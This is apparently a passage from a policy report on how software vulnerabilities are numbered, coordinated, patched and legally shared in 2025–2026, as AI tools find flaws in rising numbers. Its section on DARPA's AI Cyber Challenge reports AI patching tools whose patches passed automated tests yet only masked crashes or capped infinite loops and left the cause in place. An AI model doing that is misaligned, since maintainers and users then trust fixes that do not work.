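
GCVE, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre CIRCL started in 2025, is a bigger departure. Each participating organisation has its own prefix and issues identifiers without asking a central body for a block of numbers, so no single funder can stop the numbering. But two organisations can more easily give the same flaw different numbers, which somebody then has to match. Tools such as RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup* help by combining advisories from national databases, vendors and community sources, but matching still takes work that a single shared number is supposed to save.

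### More records than anyone forecast

The CVE programme published about 48,000 records in 2025. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecast about 50,000 for the year, and in April Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135. VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning.

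Most of the increase came in the second half of the year. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. CISA put the total at just over 67,000 on 18 September, which implies more than 500 new records a day over the following eight weeks, compared with an average of 174 early in the year.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the new records to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic had been credited with only 442 of them by early November, about 0.5% of the year's total, so there must be many other people and companies searching too. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploited flaws, the total has also risen because the programme allows more organisations to issue numbers.

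In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record with analysis. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but at that pace it would have covered less than half of the records published so far in 2026. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

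Since 15 April, NIST has prioritised flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. Other flaws still appear in the NVD, but NIST labels them lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It also moved the entire backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which removed those flaws from the queue without analysis (NIST, 2026). Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular flaw, and it will consider the request when it has time.

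Prioritising is sensible when there are too many flaws to handle. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit a stable share of only about 1.4% of flaws, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A program that many dental practices use, but no federal agency does, could easily fall outside NIST's priorities. A bank can buy the missing information from a commercial supplier, but a small practice probably can't, and it may not realise that its scanner lacks this information.

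Many experienced users had already lost confidence in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The inspector general surveyed people who had signed an open letter about the NVD in April 2024, and 75% said they now relied on it less, though 80% agreed that it offered data they could not get elsewhere. The signatories were critics to begin with, so other users may be more satisfied.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

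CISA wants the companies whose AI models find many software flaws to do more of the work of recording them. In April Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads its vulnerability response branch, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. An ENISA official also welcomed the idea of them becoming numbering authorities.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial. An AI company that takes part must:

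- have a person validate each finding and provide evidence that others can reproduce
- check for duplicates before assigning a number
- leave the numbering to the vendor if the vendor is itself a numbering authority
- tell any other vendor that it may choose an authority, and wait 72 hours before assigning the number itself
- suggest a fix or another way to reduce the risk where feasible, unless the maintainers don't want suggestions
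- assign no number if the flaw has no meaningful security relevance in real use.

These rules would spare maintainers some of the sorting that Anthropic's scanner left to curl's developers. But people would have to check every finding before it got a number, and Anthropic already has a large backlog of unchecked ones.

The 72-hour rule could cause trouble because the document does not make clear when the 72 hours begin. Once they end, the company can both assign a number and publish the record. If they begin when the company first contacts a vendor, a record could appear three days later, long before a volunteer has written a fix. The pilot's instruction to minimise avoidable exposure should discourage this, but a clearly defined starting point would be safer.

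The board discussed the pilot in August and set up a small group to look at the scope of each authority, duplicates and who gets credit for a finding. Credit matters because AI companies use the number of flaws they find to advertise their models. The same company would find the flaw, decide that it deserved a record and benefit from the total. Human validation reduces that conflict of interest, but the validator may work for the company.

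### Plans to rebuild the records

CISA published a framework for improving the CVE programme on 22 September. It covers governance, participation, technical systems and the quality of individual records. Its suggested measures include how often authorities must correct records and how quickly the programme resolves conflicts of interest. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the framework sets no targets or deadlines. Nobody can therefore use it yet to show that CISA has failed.

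NIST asked the public on 12 August how to modernise the NVD and accepted comments until 13 October. It asked which tasks AI could take over and which still needed human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reported that NIST also asked whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores were good enough for an AI-driven environment. NIST is already building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help with enrichment.

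Automation could help most with the product lists, since preparing them is slow and repetitive. It would help less with scoring severity. When the inspector general's team tried an AI model, its scores were about as inconsistent as the specialists' own.

*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, responds to NIST's request by proposing structural changes to the whole CVE system. Leiserson's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, had earlier proposed a global vulnerability catalogue. Other governments would help fund and operate it, and its governance would be more open than the CVE programme's is now. The institute wanted the White House and CISA to begin by talking to foreign governments. Shared funding would address the dependence on one country's budget, but several governments might take much longer than one to agree on a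 new rule when the number of flaws doubles within a year.

### Whether companies should pay

US funding has given the world one shared, free set of vulnerability numbers for more than 25 years. Critics quoted in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) said it has also created a single point of failure. Companies could easily afford to take over the funding, since even the larger of the two contract figures, $57.8 million, is little more than 1% of the $5 billion that IBM and Red Hat promised for Lightwell.

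CISA opposes this. Andersen argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that private organisations put shareholder value ahead of national security and that industry capture would erode trust. The CVE Foundation has no shareholders, so the first objection applies only indirectly, through its donors. The risk of capture is more serious. A vendor that paid a large part of the budget might press for slower publication of flaws in its own products, and an AI company might press for looser rules on what counts as a flaw. CISA also has its own interests, and Andersen was defending his agency's role.

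Conflicts of interest already exist under public funding. Vendors number and describe flaws in their own products, and they have an obvious reason to make those flaws look minor. NIST used to provide a separate, publicly funded severity score for every flaw, but since April it has not routinely done so when the vendor has supplied one. NIST officials had warned that vendors' scores might be biased, although they gave the inspector general no evidence. The lost check was probably weak, because independent scorers disagree so much.

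Company money would not necessarily be steadier either. Companies lose interest too, as they did in the years after Heartbleed, and a voluntary donor can leave more easily than a government can end a contract. Having several funders helps only if the programme can survive losing any one of them. The NVD had two funders, and when CISA withdrew its half of the money, NIST's managers were slow to replace it.

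A fund that several governments and companies pay into, with a limit on each contributor's share, would be safer than the present arrangement or a purely private one. The funders would also need to stay out of decisions about individual flaws. CISA has said it is evaluating ways to diversify the programme's funding while keeping it public and vendor-neutral, which leaves room for such a fund. It does not seem to have said how much control it would give up in return.

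## Which arrangement is faster, and where the time goes

One argument for letting industry lead is that companies can keep up with fast-moving attackers and government agencies can't. This claim is hard to test because several people have to handle a flaw before anyone is safer, and each coordinator speeds up only some of the steps.

For a single machine, the exposure period runs from the day somebody finds a flaw to the day the operator installs the fix:

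exposure period = time to validate + time to notify + time to fix + time to install

Validation ends when someone confirms that the flaw is real, notification ends when the people who can fix it receive the report, and fixing ends with the release of a corrected version. Validation and notification can come in either order, since Anthropic sends some maintainers unchecked reports. If steps overlap, adding their durations overstates the total delay.

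If validation takes 10 days, notification 5, the fix 30 and installation 43, the whole process takes 88 days. The installation figure is the median for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The other figures are assumed. A clearinghouse that halved the validation time would save five days, or about 6% of the total, while an operator who halved the installation time would save about three weeks. A faster clearinghouse may therefore make little difference to a hospital.

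| Part of the period | Government coordinators | AI companies | Industry hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | Gold Eagle's software sorts large batches of reports | Outside firms reproduce some of the findings | Engineers run the exploit and merge duplicates |
| Notify | CISA pursues vendors that don't answer and publishes advisories | Staff write to maintainers directly | Engineers contact maintainers, and Athena warns security companies early |
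| Fix | CISA may publish after 45 days, but the vendor still has to write the fix | Models draft patches, and publication deadlines add pressure | Engineers write patches and backports |
| Install | CISA can order federal agencies to install a fix | Little influence beyond their own customers and partners | Members get repaired copies, sometimes before the public |

A hub can shorten the period for one group and lengthen it for another, as Athena's 30-day wait does.

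*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) defines these intervals more precisely. Its framework, VTEM, uses nine dates in the life of a flaw, including those of its discovery, its report to the vendor, the release of a fix and the fix's installation. VTEM's "total time to patch" runs from discovery to the fix's release, so it covers the first three parts of the sum above. Its "time of exposure" covers only the last part, from release to installation. VTEM also has a date for a third party's fix, which would suit Athena and Lightwell. The researchers tested the framework on flaws whose dates they knew first-hand, because vendors and coordinators seldom publish such dates.

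Writing the fix used to take much of the time. *Talos* (2017) examined bug reports and split the work into triage, building the patch, and testing that it broke nothing else. The period before a patch averaged about a month and a half. For the eight flaws whose patches took more than a day to create, developers spent 89% of the time building the patch. AI models can now draft many patches in minutes, so the delay now probably comes from people checking them.

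### Anthropic's unpatched reports

Faster validation helps only if maintainers can handle the extra reports. If they can't, the reports wait in a longer queue:

growth of the backlog per day = reports per day × (1 − share of duplicates) − fixes per day

One fix resolves all reports of the same flaw, so duplicates drop out. Anthropic's dashboard allows a rough calculation. Anthropic gave totals for 22 May 2026 and new ones for 2 November, 164 days later.

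| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 | 21.3 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 532 | 3.2 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 | 18.0 |

If none of the reports were duplicates, maintainers would have had to patch about 6.6 times as fast to stop the backlog from growing. At their actual rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog that remained in November, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

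Removing duplicates alone would probably not have stopped the backlog from growing. If 30% of the reports were duplicates, as Akrites estimated for its own, maintainers would still have had about 15 distinct flaws a day to fix and would have needed to patch 4.6 times as fast to keep up. The backlog would have stayed level only if about 85% of the reports were duplicates. Anthropic had already removed many of its own duplicates from the November total, so an outside clearinghouse would probably find fewer left to remove.

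The calculation is probably too pessimistic, though. Anthropic doesn't know of every patch, and some reports don't need one because they are wrong, repeat an earlier report, or describe something the maintainers don't consider a threat.

Patches also lag behind reports. The patched share doubled between the two dates, from 6% to 12%, and the pace seems to have picked up. The dashboard showed 421 patches at some point in September. Maintainers released at least 3.3 patches a day from then until 2 November, up from 2.5 to 3.2 a day before then.

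Anthropic also changed its counting rules between the two dates. In May it attributed the findings to Mythos Preview, while the November totals include other Claude models. It did not remove duplicates until the autumn. Part of the change in either row may therefore reflect the new rules.

These errors would have to be large for the backlog not to have been growing. Even if only half the reports needed a patch and maintainers had released twice as many patches as Anthropic knew of, they would still have had to work about 1.6 times as fast to keep up with the reports. The conclusion that the backlog was growing is therefore safer than the figure of 6.6.

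A hub could stop the growth by getting about 18 more fixes a day accepted. Akrites has promised enough capacity for this, if maintainers can review the patches and other finders do not use up that capacity. The figures do not show whether a government coordinator would do better, because Gold Eagle has published no similar count.

### How fast attackers move

A long exposure period matters most when attackers find the flaw before it ends. The most useful recent study of this is *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for Google. It examines disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026.

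Google recorded attacks on 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.6 a month. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August alone. The rest were n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after the public fix. Subtracting zero-days from the monthly totals suggests that n-days rose from two or three a month to six or seven.

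Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of software, read announcements and adapt published demonstration code. If so, attackers are getting faster in the period after the coordinator has finished its work but before the operator has installed the patch.

Operators may have only days to patch a flaw found by AI. Hacktron AI, an automated research agent, discovered CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote access software. According to Greig, one group of attackers used the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. They stole data and installed further malware. An operator who took the median 43 days to patch would have been exposed to all six groups.

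But Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. VulnCheck's estimate of 1.4% is about six times higher, presumably because the two companies accept different evidence of an attack. Google's figure may also be lower because some of the flaws it counted had been public for only a few weeks. On either figure, a coordinator that picked out the few dangerous flaws would protect people better than one that handled every report a little faster.

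Dangerous flaws have become harder to pick out. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures Google rated high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they were still only 3% of the total. The number of flaws with that rating that were attacked rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

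AI-found flaws also looked more dangerous than others. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributed this largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at sensitive systems. Its sample is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Google called the attacks on AI-found flaws an early sign and did not claim to have established a trend.

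### How a patch can come after an exploit

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Time to exploit is counted from the day the patch comes out. Attackers can find a flaw and use it before the vendor knows about it. Once a victim or a researcher notices, the vendor writes a patch and investigators work out when the attacks began. If the first attack came 20 days before the patch, the time to exploit is minus 20 days. All the zero-days that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted for 2025 now have patches.

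A few very early attacks can bring the mean down to minus seven days even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch and three others four days after theirs, the mean is minus seven, although three of the four vendors released a patch first. The mean also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploited, which are the vast majority.

The mean may also be a poor guide to 2026. Zero-days made up about three quarters of the exploited flaws Google counted in 2025 and about 60% in the first eight months of 2026. As the share of n-days grows, the mean could rise back above zero even while attackers get faster.

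AI probably had little to do with the figure for 2025. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI". That may be changing. Google has since found a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. It said in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it may have stopped a large attack by discovering the exploit first.

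When attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, installing the patch quickly is not enough. In September, Citrix fixed two zero-days in NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. Mascellino reported that Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told customers to look for intruders before patching, because a patch might not remove an attacker already inside.

### Deadlines for developers

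CISA, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic all use the threat of publication to make developers fix flaws sooner. Most of the research on whether this works is old. Arora and colleagues found that developers release patches sooner after disclosure and that open-source developers patch faster than others, according to *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019). *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites an estimate that immediate disclosure makes vendors release a fix 35 days earlier.

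Those 35 days come with a risk, because when a finder publishes a flaw before there is a fix, attackers can use it until the fix arrives. *The Sound of Silence* also cites a study of six projects in which developers took an average of 52 days after disclosure to release a fix.

Later studies found similar delays. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) summarizes two of them:

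- In a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities, 26.4% still had no patch 30 days after disclosure.
- In a study of 1,396 reports about packages for the Python programming language, developers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), most vendors fixed the flaw first and announced it a mean of 17 days later. Where the announcement came first, the fix took a mean of 40 days, but there were only seven such cases.

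These results support a private period followed by a deadline, which all three organisations use, but they are weaker evidence for shortening the private period. The older research dealt mostly with vendors who could have fixed a flaw sooner but chose to do other things. Many of today's maintainers have no spare time, and a deadline does not give them more. Anthropic is betting that AI-written patches will make up for that lack of time.

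No study yet seems to have tested whether deadlines speed up fixes when AI finds vulnerabilities in large numbers. Anthropic's deadlines get shorter in January 2027, so researchers could compare how long maintainers take to fix vulnerabilities before and after the change. They would have to account for improvements in the models over the same months.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

Government most clearly affects speed at the last step, installing patches. CISA keeps a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), flaws that attackers have already used. A 2021 directive required federal agencies to fix listed flaws by set dates. Other organisations could follow the list voluntarily.

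In 2024, Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, found that organisations fixed flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list about 3.5 times faster than other flaws. The median times were 174 days and 621 days, according to Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 35 times faster than others*, whose title omits the decimal point in 3.5. This does not prove that the list caused the difference, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and many operators would have hurried to fix those anyway.

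Bitsight's other comparison is more informative because it covers organisations with different obligations under the same list. SC Magazine reported that federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines, and that only 40% of the others met them. The obligation probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because agencies differ from companies in other ways.

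Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only completed fixes, in which case the typical delay is longer. Bitsight measured something different, so the difference between its 174 days and Verizon's 43 does not show progress.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analysed more than a billion patching records for flaws on CISA's list, from 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. For the most critical flaws, organisations that patched by hand were slower than the attackers 88% of the time, and half of those flaws had a working exploit before a patch existed. But 15% of organisations had patched by the time CISA listed the flaw. Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it has a reason to stress the failures of manual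 work. Even so, the fastest organisations did not need CISA's list, and the others still had to patch after the listing.

CISA itself is fairly quick. For flaws published since 2022, Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) reports a median of nine days from CVE record to listing, with nearly half listed within a week. Some of those nine days may have passed before any attack occurred, but the attackers who used the BeyondTrust flaw needed only four days.

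On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 directive with a stricter one, BOD 26-04. Agencies must now ask four questions about each flaw:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give control of the system?
- Are attackers already using the flaw?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. CISA (2026) told agencies to defer less risky flaws, which should free staff for the urgent ones. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

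Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws and now works for the security company runZero, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies had 180 days to adopt the new timetable, so it starts on 7 December 2026, and evidence of whether they can meet it will come after that.

### Automated patching in DARPA's competition

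The best controlled evidence on automated repair comes from a government project, the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) describes the design and analyses the results.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of AI credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of programs such as curl, most modelled on past flaws. A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Later submissions earned fewer points, and careless ones lowered a team's score.

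Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 real ones.

Forty-five minutes is much shorter than the month and a half in the *Talos* study, but it covers less of the work. The systems did not have to persuade a maintainer, support older versions or schedule a release. They did have to keep running, and several failed to do so. Two strong teams fell behind around the time they encountered a program that needed about a terabyte of disk space to build.

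A patch can also pass every automated test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler tools, Claude Code and a basic patching agent, and had security experts review the patches. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the basic agent (46%), all of which had passed the tests. Among the more accurate competition systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

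Some patches hid the crash and left its cause in place. For several flaws that made a program loop forever, the tools only limited the number of repetitions. Another patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave edges the wrong colours.

Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and checking them took a person-week. The experts who checked them had the organisers' notes on each flaw and got through about ten patches per working day. At that pace, three full-time reviewers could check a patch for every report Anthropic sends, but the reports went to 680 projects, and each project needs a reviewer who knows its code.

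This test used models from 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. There doesn't seem to be an equally careful study of the 2026 models.

DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in software people use. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid $10,000 per flaw, for a total of $830,000 of the $1.4 million it had set aside. It released the finalists' systems as open source, so a maintainer can run one without applying to an AI company for access. Infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt them. The third-placed team, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

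### Whether industry must lead because government is slow

Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (May 2026) that solutions should come from industry first because "problems move faster than government can keep up." In Tews's view, the government should learn from companies, set minimum standards and fill the gaps they leave.

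Tews relied on one case, Anthropic's decision in May to let Glasswing's partners share their findings. Tews thought a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments. But Anthropic was loosening its own contract without burdening the partners, which is far easier than writing a rule that binds people who object. Tews also claimed the change happened "entirely within the industry", but financial regulators had been pressing for wider sharing.

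Tews's side has better examples, such as NIST's failure to replace the NVD's contractor despite more than a year's warning. A company whose income depended on the NVD would not have let that happen.

#### Launching

Industry started first. Anthropic launched Glasswing eight weeks before Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, and 14 weeks before the White House announced that Gold Eagle was working. But the government took only six weeks to get from the order to that announcement, and CISA issued its new patching directive eight days after the order. Akrites planned to take about ten weeks or more from its announcement to its first automated reports, and Athena took about 15 weeks from launch to its first disclosures.

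These dates are a rough guide at best. Companies usually announce a project after months of private preparation, whereas an executive order makes the starting date public. CISA must have started on its directive before June. Gold Eagle may be "working" in only a minimal sense, since the government has published no results.

#### Finding

Companies have been much faster at finding vulnerabilities. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in about four months, while DARPA's finalists found 83 real ones in the months after their contest. The budgets were vastly different and most of the partners' findings are secret, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

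DARPA's contest nevertheless showed, eight months before Glasswing existed, that AI systems could find and repair flaws in real programs. Theori's Tyler Nighswander said of the excitement about Mythos that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while". The contest combined public prize money, private and university teams, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it fits neither the claim that government cannot keep up nor the opposite claim.

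#### Fixing and installing

Tews's argument is weakest on fixing flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, its own product, while maintainers had patched only 12% of Anthropic's reports after a year. Anthropic's models found both sets of flaws, so the difference is probably mostly due to who had the time and authority to make the repairs. A government coordinator would face the same shortage of maintainers.

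Government-led coordination is better at getting patches installed in one area, federal agencies, because CISA can give them orders. Private hubs may do as well for their members, since a bank that receives a signed backport has less work to do, but the hubs have not published how many members installed a backport or how quickly.

Several tempting comparisons do not work:

- Gold Eagle against Akrites. Neither has published how long its cases take.
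- The 12% of Anthropic's reports that maintainers have patched against the 26% of listed flaws that organisations have fixed. The first figure counts releases by the original project, and the second counts installed fixes for flaws under attack.
- Athena's 2,000 patches in June against Anthropic's 629. Athena counted repaired private copies, and Anthropic counted public releases.

Coordinators could make a fair comparison possible by publishing the dates when each closed case was reported, the report was confirmed, the vendor was notified and the fix came out. They would not need to name the product. Analysts would still need to compare flaws of similar severity in similar projects, because finders choose where to send their reports. If finders take the easy cases straight to maintainers and only the difficult ones to Gold Eagle, as Chainguard's Dan Lorenc expects, Gold Eagle will look slow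 even if it works well.

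## Legal protection for sharing vulnerability information

A coordinator can help only with flaws that somebody reports, and a company's lawyers may advise against reporting. In the United States, the main protection for companies that report flaws is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "2015 sharing law"). The law is usually abbreviated "CISA 2015" but is separate from CISA, the agency Congress created in 2018. Gold Eagle and the private hubs both depend on the law, which Congress has let lapse twice since September 2025.

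### Why a company might keep quiet

Before the law, a company that reported a vulnerability risked revealing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or facing shareholder lawsuits, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A company's lawyers might raise any of these concerns:

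- Lawsuits. If thieves later steal customers' data, the customers could use the report to show that the company knew about the flaw. A supplier could claim that the report revealed its secrets or hurt its sales.
- Regulators. The agency that receives the report might pass it to one that can fine the company.
- Public-records requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for documents it holds, including reports from companies.
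- Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Rivals who exchange technical information and agree on what to fix first can look as if they are doing that.
- Loss of privilege. A court normally cannot make a company hand over confidential advice from its lawyers, but the company may lose that protection by showing the advice to outsiders.

CNAS uses the ILOVEYOU virus to illustrate the harm of not sharing information. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for financial companies learned of the virus hours before the government did but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices. CNAS does not show that legal fears kept the body from alerting the agencies, but the episode was one of several that led Congress to act.

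### Whether the law covers a flaw found by AI

The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) sets out both definitions. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, most of which concern attacks, such as hostile probing of a network. The list also includes security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them. A security vulnerability is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control.

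An AI-found flaw counts as a cyber threat indicator even if nobody has exploited it, because the definition doesn't require an attack or depend on who or what found the flaw. One of the departments' examples is a software publisher sharing a vulnerability it has discovered in its product. A working exploit should also count.

Legal protection is less certain for findings that turn out to be wrong. Most of the findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in November were ordinary bugs, which do not help anyone defeat a security control. The definition includes "anomalous activity that appears to indicate" a vulnerability, which may cover some honest mistakes, but it is less clear that it would cover a thousand unchecked guesses about source code. The departments also warn that the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably include too much other material to qualify.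 A company that checks its findings before sharing them is more likely to be protected.

A patch probably counts as a defensive measure, which is any technique or other measure that is applied to a system and "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* treats fixes this way. The departments give firewall rules, detection signatures and similar tools as examples, but say the list is not complete. The definition excludes anything that substantially harms another organisation's system without its consent. A patch that a customer chooses to install should therefore qualify, but a program that broke into customers' machines to install it would not.

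The protection applies only if the company shares the information for a cybersecurity purpose and removes personal details that it knows are not directly related to a threat. Removing such details is easy when the information describes a flaw in source code, but a crash file from a live banking system could contain customers' account details.

The law may not cover some of the information a clearinghouse needs. Gold Eagle has to know which code companies plan to scan so that it can prevent duplicate searches, but those plans do not describe vulnerabilities. In *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expected Gold Eagle to rely on information about how AI models behave as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law does not specifically address AI. CNAS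 thought companies were discouraged from cooperating because they were unsure what the law covers.

### Reports to the government and sharing between companies

| Protection | Reports to the federal government | Sharing between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to share despite conflicting laws, such as privacy laws | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity from lawsuits over the act of sharing | Only through the Department of Homeland Security's channels or a few other routes | Yes |
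| Exemption from antitrust law | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Yes | Matters only if a public body holds the information |
| Ban on using the information against the company in regulatory proceedings | Yes | Matters only if the information reaches a regulator |
| Preservation of legal privilege | Yes | Less certain |

The condition on immunity matters for Gold Eagle because Treasury leads it. According to guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, a company that reports a flaw to another agency does not get the immunity, even if that agency immediately forwards the report to Homeland Security. A bank that emailed a flaw to its usual contact at Treasury would keep the antitrust and public-records protections, but would not be immune from lawsuits for sharing the information.

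Reporting through CISA, part of Homeland Security, looks safer. GovCIO Media & Research described Gold Eagle as working within VINCE, CISA's case-handling platform. The department's recognized channels include an automated feed, a web form, email and some of its other programmes. The government does not seem to have said whether Gold Eagle or VINCE-NT, the platform's new version, is a recognized channel. A short public statement could remove much of this doubt, although the departments' guidance does not have the force of law.

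The immunity covers only the act of sharing. A company that reports a flaw and then leaves its customers exposed for a year can still be sued for neglecting it. Using these channels also does not satisfy any separate duty to report an incident.

Companies that share vulnerability information with one another get immunity from lawsuits without having to use a government channel, so a report to Athena or Akrites may have clearer protection than a report to Gold Eagle. Private hubs still rely on a public law for this protection. The antitrust exemption makes it easier for competitors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft to share information about flaws and fixes through Akrites, though it may not cover every decision about whose problem to address first.

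Older private bodies rely on the law in the same way. CNAS credits the law with the growth of the centres through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. Congress's revival of the law in November 2025 resolved doubts about companies taking part in such centres, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

### The lapses and extensions

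Congress gave the law a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025. The funding bill that reopened the federal government on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, as reported in Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.

The law lapsed again for a few days, until a bill enacted on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026. The extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so it should also protect companies that shared information during the lapses. Congress then moved the expiry date to 11 December in another short-term funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

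*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again. The law would lapse for a third time that Friday unless Congress acted.

Before the first lapse, a legislative staffer quoted by CNAS estimated that the flow of threat information might fall by 80% to 90%. Companies kept sharing, although they had to reassess risks such as public-records requests, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". However, he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. The lapses were short,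 and companies could reasonably expect Congress to revive the law, so a permanent end might do more damage.

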